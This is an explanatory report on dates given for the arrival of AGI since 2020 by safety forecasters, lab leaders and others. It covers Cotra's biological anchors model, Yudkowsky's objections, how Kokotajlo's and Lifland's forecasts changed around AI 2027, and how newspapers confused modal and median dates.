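# When AGI would arrive: dates given by AI-risk forecasters, lab leaders and effective accelerationists since 2020

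## What a stated AGI date means and who has been giving them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 article, and the researchers Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss popularised it in the early 2000s, according to Goldman's *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (2025). Since 2020, people who fear AGI, people who are building it and people who want it sooner have all publicly given dates for its arrival, and many have since changed them.

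These dates are hard to compare. Some speakers mean the year in which AGI becomes possible, others mean the year by which it is more likely than not, and they may also mean quite different systems by "AGI". Someone who says 2027 and someone who says 2030 may therefore expect the same developments, and one person could give both years without changing their mind.

### Why the record starts with GPT-3

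OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020. It is a language model, a neural network that learns by predicting the next word of a text. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ten times more than any earlier ordinary (non-sparse) language model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Brown, Mann and colleagues, explained that earlier models usually needed further training on thousands of examples of a task to do it well. The researchers instead put a few worked examples into the text that GPT-3 had to continue, and left its parameters unchanged. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score matched or beat those of models that were specially trained for the test and also couldn't look anything up. Examples often helped larger models more. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests of inference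 and reading comprehension.

GPT-3 matters for AGI dates because Brown and colleagues had changed little apart from the model's size. If a larger model of much the same design picks up abilities that nobody trained into it, then the arrival of AGI depends partly on how fast companies can pay for larger models, which forecasters can at least try to estimate. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern admitted to having expected the gains to flatten out by about 100 billion parameters. They had not, and Gwern took this as support for an old and unpopular idea that simple networks become generally intelligent once they are big enough and learn from enough varied data. Gwern added that models with trillions of parameters were already within reach of existing budgets.

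The GPT-3 paper met "no fanfare and much scoffing" in 2020, as Gwern recalled two years later in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. People were already giving dates for AGI by then. In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan defined AGI as a system that matches or exceeds humans at 95% or more of economically valuable work, and gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. In August 2020, he moved that date to 2045 in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*. He had changed his mind before people began playing with GPT-3, though GPT-3 prompted him to write. He moved the date partly because he now credited computing power with about 65% of progress towards AGI, up from half.

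In the same month, readers of LessWrong, a web forum where many people who worry about AI gather, posted probability distributions for when human-level AGI would arrive in a *Forecasting Thread* (2020). The pooled forecast, weighted by readers' votes, reached 50% in June 2047. Several contributors saw a real chance that scaling up GPT-3 would lead to AGI, according to *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*. The year 2020 is a convenient starting point, but forecasters were already giving dates before they had GPT-3 to extrapolate from.

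### Who gives the dates

Safety forecasters are people whose public work on AI is mainly about the catastrophes it might cause. They publish dates because any plan to prevent a catastrophe depends on how much time is left. They include Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, who wrote their early forecasts at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*.

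The lab leaders are easier to identify because their jobs define the group. They are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023. They see models before release, but they also raise money on what they promise those models will become, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether their dates reflect inside knowledge or salesmanship.

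Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants people to develop AI and other technology as fast as they can. Guillaume Verdon announced it on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, and two months later he and a pseudonymous co-founder, bayeslord, set out its ideas in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). People join mostly by saying they belong. The movement caught the attention of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and of Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and some sympathisers like them add "e/acc" to their online names and profiles, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. An investor who does this may support the whole philosophy or may just be showing irritation with regulators.

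The camps also overlap in other ways. In May 2023 leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a public statement warning of the "risk of extinction from AI", which is the safety forecasters' central worry. Musk signed a March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause work on the strongest models for six months, and according to Goldman he founded xAI that same month. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and gave AGI dates before, during and after his time there. The founders of e/acc have repeatedly said that they support work on aligning AI with human welfare. It therefore seems best to sort people by the role in which they spoke, while recognizing that a lab leader who gives a date may share much of the safety camp's fear.

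Forecasting sites belong to no camp. On Metaculus, the best known, anyone can submit a probability distribution for a question. The site combines these forecasts into a community prediction and scores forecasters once the answer is known. This works well for short, clear questions, but AGI is hard to define briefly and clearly, so the site has to write concrete resolution criteria, the conditions that settle when AGI counts as having arrived. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that such criteria define AGI more narrowly and that a narrower definition is easier to meet, which probably makes the sites' dates earlier than those of surveys with broader definitions.

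### What the year in a forecast can mean

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years, and any single year they mention summarizes that spread. Suppose that on 1 January 2026 a forecaster holds the following view about when AGI, under some fixed definition, will arrive.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
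| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 12% | 36% |
| 2029 | 9% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 73% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% (1% a year) | 88% |
| After 2050, or never | 12% | |

For our forecaster, 2027 is the most likely single year, or the mode. The cumulative probability passes 50% during 2030, so the median date, by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in that year. The forecaster can truthfully give either year when asked when AGI will arrive, but a forecaster who answers 2027 still thinks there is a 76% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year. The mode comes before the median because AGI could be delayed by decades but cannot arrive earlier than now, which gives the distribution a long tail. A mean would be no use, because any chance that AGI never arrives leaves it without a finite value.

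The most likely year and the median year can be much further apart in real forecasts. In the 2020 thread, Ethan Perez gave a 25% chance that scaling and combining existing techniques would produce AGI, most likely around 2029. He assigned the other 75% to breakthroughs that nobody could foresee and spread it evenly over the century, except for 15% that he left for dates after 2100. His most likely years are therefore in the late 2020s, but the cumulative probability does not reach 50% until the early 2050s.

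Several newspapers, including the Guardian, have confused the mode with the median. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, built its story around a modal year. The newspapers later compared that year with a new median-based forecast and treated the whole gap as a change of mind. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to correct this mistake in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Part of the gap did reflect a change of mind, because their medians had also moved. In fairness to the newspapers, Lifland himself said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario gave what its writers thought most likely, and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode.

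Many speakers give neither figure. "AGI could come by 2035" means only that the chance is too large to ignore, and "AGI will come no later than 2070" means that the chance of a longer wait is small. The same person can believe both. In 2020, Irpan gave AGI a 10% chance by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2070, so he could have given an interviewer any of those dates, depending on the question. A "possible by" date is also very hard to refute, because if the year passes without AGI, the speaker can fairly reply that they only said "could".

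Companies also give dates as goals, to show staff and investors what they are working towards. A company's leaders may set a goal that they expect to miss, so it becomes a forecast only when somebody says that they expect to meet it. Anthropic gave a forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", Amodei's preferred term, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes this as the only official AGI timeline from an AI company that its author knew of. Goldman paraphrases Amodei himself as making a weaker claim, that powerful AI *could* arrive by 2027.

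A stated date also depends on the conditions attached to it. In *Updating my AI timelines*, written in late 2022, the forecaster Matthew Barnett gave a median of 2047 and a mode of about 2035 for transformative AI, which he tied to the first year of world economic growth above 30% or an event of comparable significance. He allowed for delays from regulation, for unrelated catastrophes and for a 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong. Without those allowances, he would weakly bet on a date before 2039, which is eight years earlier than his median. Kokotajlo, Lifland and a co-author acknowledged in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they had never been very clear about whether their dates allowed for political slowdowns. Their supplementary material implied that the dates did, while some of the three had explicitly assumed no slowdowns. They now state that their dates assume development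 goes as fast as is technically feasible.

A conditional date can look wrong if its condition fails. One reader of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) pointed out that if regulation delayed AI by twenty years, every forecast that had left it out would look bad in hindsight for omitting one of the biggest factors. The same reader accepted that this misleads nobody if the forecaster states the condition up front.

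Finally, some people say that AGI is already here. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that OpenAI said AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with its model Astra, released on 3 September 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark. These people are judging much the same technology but disagree about what “AGI” means, so waiting a few years will not settle their dispute.

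### Horizon and milestone

The horizon of a forecast is the time between the day someone makes it and the date it names. In April 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted "AGI within three to five years", which means 2028 to 2030. The same words in April 2020 would have meant 2023 to 2025, and would by now be wrong on most definitions. Irpan's median moved only five years between his two forecasts, from 2050 to 2045, but his horizon shrank by ten, from thirty-five years to twenty-five. If a forecaster's horizon never shrinks, the predicted date moves back a year every year. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of old predictions in which people tended to put AGI fifteen to twenty-five years away no matter when they were asked, but caution that the dataset was small.

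A slipping date doesn't prove that habit, however. Suppose our invented forecaster reaches 1 January 2028 without AGI and has learned nothing else. The 24% on 2026 and 2027 is gone, and the remaining 76% is scaled up to 100%. The modal year moves from 2027 to 2028, and the median from 2030 to 2033. The median moved three years only because AGI did not arrive in two years when the forecaster already thought it unlikely to, though a journalist might see the change as a retreat. To keep the median at 2030, the forecaster would have needed evidence that progress was faster than expected. When a forecast was made therefore matters nearly as much as the date it gives.

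A stated AGI date depends heavily on which milestone it refers to. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of the full automation of labour by 2116. Many readers would take these for the same milestone, yet the dates are 69 years apart. Some of the gap arises because a capability can exist in a laboratory before it spreads through the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

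Thresholds for AGI range from something like a well-educated person in conversation to a system better than top experts at everything. Kokotajlo and Lifland's "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is near the demanding end. Even one person's forecasts may use several thresholds. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's history of Kokotajlo's AGI medians, the November 2020 entry is based on a remark about a "point of no return", and the November 2023 entry on the automation of 99% of remote jobs. The 2018 entry is a later estimate of the median that "30% by 2040" would have implied.

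For these reasons, the report attributes a date to a speaker below only if the speaker gave it, and includes the milestone the speaker named. If a speaker said that something "could" happen by 2027, the report keeps the "could", and it does not infer a median date from a confident tone.

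## Safety forecasters before AI 2027: Cotra, Karnofsky and Yudkowsky

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive by working out when somebody could afford to train it. Her employer, Open Philanthropy, was deciding how much to spend on AI risk and wanted to know how soon the risk might arrive. She posted her report on LessWrong that September as *Draft report on AI timelines*, and asked readers not to share it widely because many of the numbers were still changing. Safety researchers argued about it for years.

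Cotra used "transformative AI" to mean AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she defined it more exactly as AI that would make the world economy double every two and a half years, instead of about every twenty-five as it does now. AI could do this while still being worse than people at some things, so the milestone may be slightly easier to reach than AGI.

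### From a brain to a date

Cotra started from the premise that the human brain achieves general intelligence with a finite amount of computation. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had already estimated how much computation the brain does. It has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing equals roughly one arithmetic operation (a FLOP). That makes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, though the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower.

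She then adjusted this figure for the difference between evolved and designed things. Human designs often lag behind nature's by a factor of a hundred or so, and cameras are still worse than eyes in several respects. But a transformative model would not need to do everything a brain does, which Cotra thought might reduce the requirement by a factor of ten. She settled on 10¹⁶ operations a second. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 Astral Codex Ten review of the report, that a Japanese supercomputer could already perform ten times that many. But training a model takes far more computation than running it, because the model has to work through an enormous number of examples.

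The number of training examples a network needs depends partly on its size. Cotra estimated that a network this powerful would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, over a thousand times as many as GPT-3, and would need about 10¹³ examples. The computation needed for each example depends on what she called the horizon, the length of time the model must act before its performance can be judged. A guess at the next word can be judged in about a second, but decisions about running a company might take years to judge. Training would therefore take roughly 10³⁰ operations multiplied by the horizon in seconds. Cotra did not know which horizon was right, so she kept three ranges and added three rougher comparisons with biology, calling all six "anchors".

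| Anchor | What training has to match | Operations needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network as powerful as the brain, with only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
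| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the route is the one that works with the least compute. (Epoch AI's 2022 explainer, *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”*, gives 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one.) The lifetime anchor gets little weight because its estimate is suspiciously low. A brain performs only about 10²⁴ operations by age 32, not many more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Even after Cotra raised the figure to allow for less efficient human design, it implied that it might already have been possible to build transformative AI. At the high end, the evolution anchor treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm. The full distribution covers about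 22 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

The rest of Cotra's model estimates the chance, for each future year, that a developer could afford the necessary training run. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so a training run of 10³³ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this sum would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output.

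That chance reached 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and about 78% by 2100. These are dates by which someone could pay for the training, but they would still need the data and the know-how. Cotra thought cheaper routes she had not modelled, such as a collection of specialised systems, would roughly offset such delays, and she rounded her median to 2050. In her sensitivity analysis, plausible medians ranged from 2040 to 2080.

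### Karnofsky's odds and Samotsvety's

Open Philanthropy cared more about the early part of the distribution than about the median. Holden Karnofsky had written in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. Cotra's report put the chance of its arriving by 2036 at about 15%. She told Filan that a believable case for AI within ten to twenty years would justify specific bets on existing companies and researchers. If the wait were at least forty years, she said, it would make more sense to work with high-school students, or with people whose children might become AI researchers.

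Karnofsky's milestone was AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. In 2021 he gave it a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Eli Lifland at first adopted these forecasts as his own. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky called biological anchors the best available method and said that his guesses were similar to its results. He suspected that Cotra's dates were, if anything, too late, because researchers might well find something cheaper than brute-force training. His median was still about ten years later than hers because, he said, he preferred to err on the side of caution with such estimates.

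He also thought people should use the method to set bounds on the date. In a follow-up on his blog, Cold Takes, he argued that over the coming century the world would probably go from having too little computation to run a brain-sized model at all to having more than even quite pessimistic estimates require. If that is right, transformative AI this century is likely. This argument holds even if the individual numbers are badly wrong, but they would have to be more accurate to choose between 2040 and 2060.

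The Samotsvety group, a small team of forecasters with strong competition records, relied mainly on judgment. Their early 2023 update gave AGI roughly a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by the early 2040s and about 80% by 2100. They defined AGI by an adversarial Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person. One reader objected that judges might still spot an AI long after it had transformed the economy. A machine might also pass the test but cost too much to replace anyone. The group's dates could therefore be too late or too early as estimates of when AI will transform the economy, and they are not directly comparable with Cotra's or Karnofsky's.

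### Cotra moves her median to 2040

Cotra brought her dates forward in August 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 (more than double her previous estimate), 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050.

Cotra's most important reason was that she now pictured an easier milestone. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, since the resulting systems could then quickly produce an AI scientist. For example, if human researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, AI that made them ten times faster would cut that to one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them, and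 programming gives quick feedback, so she gave more weight to the short horizons.

She also revised her forecast because she expected profitable AI products to attract more research money than her trend lines allowed for. Deep learning had kept improving for two more years, and models had mastered some benchmarks sooner than forecasters expected. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Most of the revision, though, came from thinking and talking with people, and comparatively little came from events.

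Some readers found it odd that the new forecast implied a nearly 4% chance of transformative AI each year between 2036 and 2040, then only 1% a year through the 2040s. Cotra replied that companies were raising their spending on training very fast, from a low base, and could not keep doing so for decades. She said progress would slow if the boom ended without transformative AI. Her critics accepted this but doubted that anyone could know the slowdown would come around 2040.

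Cotra has since moved her forecast earlier again. In an online comment, she put her 25% date about a year after another forecaster's and her median one or two years after his or hers, which implies about 2028 for the 25% date and 2031 or 2032 for the median. The milestone in that exchange was considerably weaker than transformative AI, so only part of the gap between 2040 and the early 2030s is a change of mind.

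### One parameter and ten years

Alexander returned to the report in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. He thought Cotra had been right about most of the hard questions. AI had improved mainly because companies built giant data centres, as she expected, and her estimates of spending and chip prices were close. But he no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible, and he traced the error mostly to her estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result.

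Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Later data from the research organisation Epoch AI put the improvement at about 200%, which means that the same computation achieves three times as much each year. Researchers combine this improvement with the growth in computation itself to get "effective compute". Cotra's figures, and those of a 2023 successor model by Tom Davidson, implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

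A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. The time needed to cross it is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth:

- At 3.6-fold growth, 12 ÷ 0.56 gives about 22 years, so AGI arrives around 2042.
- With only the algorithmic figure corrected, from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, total growth is about 8.3-fold. Then 12 ÷ 0.92 gives 13 years, or 2033.
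- At the full 10.7-fold, 12 ÷ 1.03 gives a little under 12 years, or 2032.

Algorithmic progress accounts for nine of the ten years. Cotra's actual median was later than 2042 because her growth rates slowed over time. When the researcher John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's full model, its estimate for AGI was 2030.

Cotra had taken her figure mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every sixteen months. She lengthened this to two or three years because she thought researchers would find it easier to improve on a narrow benchmark than on something as broad as transformative AI. Later work suggested instead that progress is faster at the frontier and slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple improvements. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

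In his 2022 review, Alexander changed several of Cotra's inputs at once. He assumed faster algorithmic progress, which made the date earlier, but also slower chip improvement, slower economic growth and much less spending, which made it later. Because these changes partly offset each other, the median moved only from 2052 to 2065. This made the model seem insensitive to its inputs and hid the effect of algorithmic progress alone. Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. His adjusted version of the model gave a median of 2036 for when the necessary computation would be available.

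A commenter on Astral Codex Ten offered a less flattering explanation, suggesting that social pressure had more or less fixed the answer in advance, and that with a better figure for algorithms, Cotra would have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that she had little freedom over that figure, since there was hardly any research to draw on. Even the sixteen-month halving time, with no adjustment, amounts to only a 1.7-fold improvement a year. The commenter then pointed to Cotra's 2022 revision, which made the date earlier in about five ways without simply raising the algorithmic figure. The revision shows that a reasonable person could have got an earlier date from the model in 2020, but it is not evidence that pressure stopped her from doing so. The commenter admitted that the charge is hard to refute.

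Alexander published his own odds in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His most likely year was about 2031. These odds assume no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. His median is four years later than the date from the corrected model, partly because he thinks AI might run short of computing power or prove unsuited to some jobs, and partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything". His definition concerns what AI could do, and he thought it as likely as not that AI would take at least another ten years to actually be doing half of those jobs.

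### Yudkowsky's objection, and his refusal to name a year

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a late 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, that no choice of inputs could make biological anchors work. He reasoned that a machine will not think the way a brain does, so the amount of computation in a brain is a poor guide to how much the machine will need. Alexander's 2022 review illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon.

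Yudkowsky also expected new ideas to make the calculation obsolete. Engineers could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920, and steady yearly gains in efficiency do not describe that change well. He therefore expected AGI to arrive much earlier than Cotra did. Either deep learning would get there quickly, or it would be slow and the many people looking for something better would probably find it before the 2050s.

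Alexander judged that Yudkowsky was basically right that AGI would come sooner than Cotra's median, but that the new paradigm had not appeared by early 2026. Deep learning had moved faster than Cotra assumed. A reply on LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), gives Yudkowsky more credit. It cites the large gains since 2024 from models that compute for longer before they answer. It estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with at most about ten times the computation used for GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the last, so much of the recent progress came from something Cotra had not modelled. One commenter answered that letting models compute for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it gives a one-off gain but doesn't change the long-run trend.

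The same reply also argues against the method more generally. A rough estimate built from five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, will typically be wrong by a factor of about five, which is often good enough. But if one of the guesses has no connection with reality, care with the other four doesn't help, and the reply takes the nematodes as a sign that Cotra's guesses had lost that connection. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors hardly matter, since removing everything except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. He seems to have been right about this, because correcting the growth rates was enough to bring the date close to current expectations. Yudkowsky seems to have been right about the direction of Cotra's error, but "well before 2050" is a wide range, and he never gave a distribution that anyone could score against hers.

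Yudkowsky deliberately avoided giving a date. In the 2021 essay, he called naming particular years harmful to clear thinking, and feared that any probabilities he put into words would be worse than his intuitions. He conceded only that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. He believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whether it arrived in 2028 or 2060. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares defend that prediction but decline to say when it will come true. He has less need for dates than Cotra and Karnofsky, who had to divide up a budget, because he wants governments to stop the work altogether and needs only to believe that there may not be much time.

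In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would end the world by the start of 2030, though Astral Codex Ten notes that he was not entirely serious. In February 2024, when pressed, he told the Guardian that humanity's remaining time looked more like five years than fifty, and that it could be two years or ten. Both statements point to human extinction around 2030. He has given no year for AGI itself that is comparable to Cotra's 2050 or Karnofsky's 2060.

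## The AI 2027 authors: Kokotajlo and Lifland

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have often revised their AGI dates and have usually explained why. In August 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of where AI might go. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote the story. He left in mid-2024 after a public split and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel. Lifland, who ranked first in a RAND forecasting programme, became one of his co-authors.

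The sequel was *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. In the story, an AI company automates its coding and then, during 2027, uses AI to improve AI until it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The story has two endings, one in which the race between developers continues and one in which it slows down. The authors meant the story as a prediction, not a recommendation.

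Kokotajlo and Lifland give separate dates for separate milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. They now use AGI to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They expect the Automated Coder to arrive before AGI.

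### Both records up to January 2026

In January 2026 AI Futures Project published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts. Where either man gave only a year, it uses the middle of that year. Some of Kokotajlo's entries are reconstructions, and others concern a different milestone.

| When Kokotajlo gave it | Median | What the entry rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Reconstructed from a 30% chance by 2040 |
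| Early 2020 | 2050 | Reconstructed from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Another milestone: a "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | His own later recollection |
| December 2022 | 2027 | His later remark that the median had been 2027 since 2022 |
| November 2023 | 2027 | Another milestone: AI able to do 99% of fully remote jobs |
| January 2025 | 2027 | Stated for AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Stated for AGI |
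| April 2025 | 2028 | Stated for the "intelligence explosion" |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | Stated for AGI |
| November 2025 | About 2030 | Stated while comparing progress with *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Stated for TED-AI |

The first two entries are unreliable as medians because Kokotajlo had given Metaculus only a probability for 2040, and a 30% chance by 2040 is compatible with a median of 2060 or 2100. The apparent twenty-year drop between 2018 and early 2020 comes from a ten-point rise in that one probability. The next drop, from 2050 to 2030, happened in the year GPT-3 was released, but the milestone also changed from AGI to the point of no return. People could lose the ability to change the outcome before AGI arrives, so the same person may give an earlier date for the point of no return than for AGI.

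Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI stayed at 2027 from late 2022 to January 2025, so the time remaining fell from more than four years to about two and a half. He said that things had gone mostly as he expected during his time at OpenAI.

Lifland's record starts in 2021. His median had fallen by 29 years by April 2025, and then it rose again.

| When Lifland gave it | Median | What the entry rests on |
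|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Another milestone: Karnofsky's dates for transformative AI, which he roughly shared |
| July 2022 | 2050 | A revision of that forecast |
| January 2024 | 2038 | A survey at a workshop for the scenario |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Listed without a source |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the April 2025 model |
| April 2025 | 2031 | His coding date plus a year |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence on programmers |
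| November 2025 | 2035 | First results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | Stated for TED-AI |

In 2021 Lifland deliberately discounted the views of people who worked on AI, because he thought the field attracted people who expected AGI soon. He gave up part of that discount in July 2022, after models did far better than he and other forecasters had predicted on MATH, a mathematics test, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved to 2038 or to 2035, but he suspects he moved to 2035 partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with earlier dates. He had been guarding against that influence three years before, so the fall from 2060 to 2031 is weaker evidence about AI than it first looks.

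### Why the dates moved later in 2025

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024, and Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was similar to that median. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, both later than in the scenario, though they still thought 2027 was the most likely year. The authors added a note explaining this in November 2025.

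Kokotajlo had first moved his forecast later, from 2027 to 2028, two months before AI 2027 was published. He credited an argument called "benchmarks and gaps", which Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing. They argued that an AI can reach the top score on a benchmark well before it can do the messier work that the benchmark represents, so a forecaster should estimate when AI will reach that score and then add time for each remaining gap. Kokotajlo suspected that he found this convincing because he had already seen progress slow in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

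The forecast published with the scenario had two versions, one using benchmarks and gaps and the other extending a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Their medians for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, were 2027 and 2028, not necessarily in that order. Lifland's own median was 2030. He allowed for the possibility that the model was based on a confusion or had left something out.

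That summer a pseudonymous critic, titotal, criticized the model in detail, and Kokotajlo and Lifland discussed the problems with titotal and corrected some of them. Some readers of the critique thought the model had a more basic problem than any error. They thought its makers had put their existing beliefs into equations, which would not persuade anyone who doubted that an intelligence explosion was near. That description seems fair, but a model of this kind can still be useful for showing which assumptions the date depends on.

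In July 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported an experiment in which experienced open-source programmers took about 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools. Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 that month, and gives this result and the corrections to the model as his reasons. Kokotajlo moved his to the end of 2029 in August, after a conversation with the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. By November he was saying that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

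The two then replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which tracks effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs and how fast effective compute is growing. As it grows, AI does more of the coding and gets better at judging which experiments are worth running, a skill the authors call research taste. Both changes speed up the search for better algorithms, so effective compute grows even faster. The inputs are uncertain, so the authors run the model many times with different values and take the median of the results.

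*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the April model did. Much of the difference comes from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. For example, if human researchers alone would take six years to build an Automated Coder, they would take three years with AI that doubled their average pace, but five with AI that raised it by only 20%.

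The forecasters' own dates moved less than the model's. Lifland's median for coding went from 2030 in April 2025 to early 2032 in January 2026, although the second date is for the slightly easier milestone. His date moved less because he had never fully believed the April model, which proved too fast. He also adjusts the new model's dates. In January he put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model did, to allow for unknown mistakes, and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research and the wider economy.

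### How newspapers reported the change

Newspapers covered the new model in early January 2026, and several described a dramatic retreat from the earlier forecast. The Guardian's headline said a leading expert had pushed back the date of the "possible destruction of humanity". The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all compared the scenario's modal year with a date from the new model, according to AI Futures Project, and the Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new median.

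The model's date was not Kokotajlo's median either. The website ran the model once with every input set to its median value, which need not give the same date as the median of many runs. It also used Lifland's inputs by default, but all four newspapers presented the result as Kokotajlo's view. The Guardian, the Mirror and the magazine Inc also wrongly implied that the authors had once been confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027.

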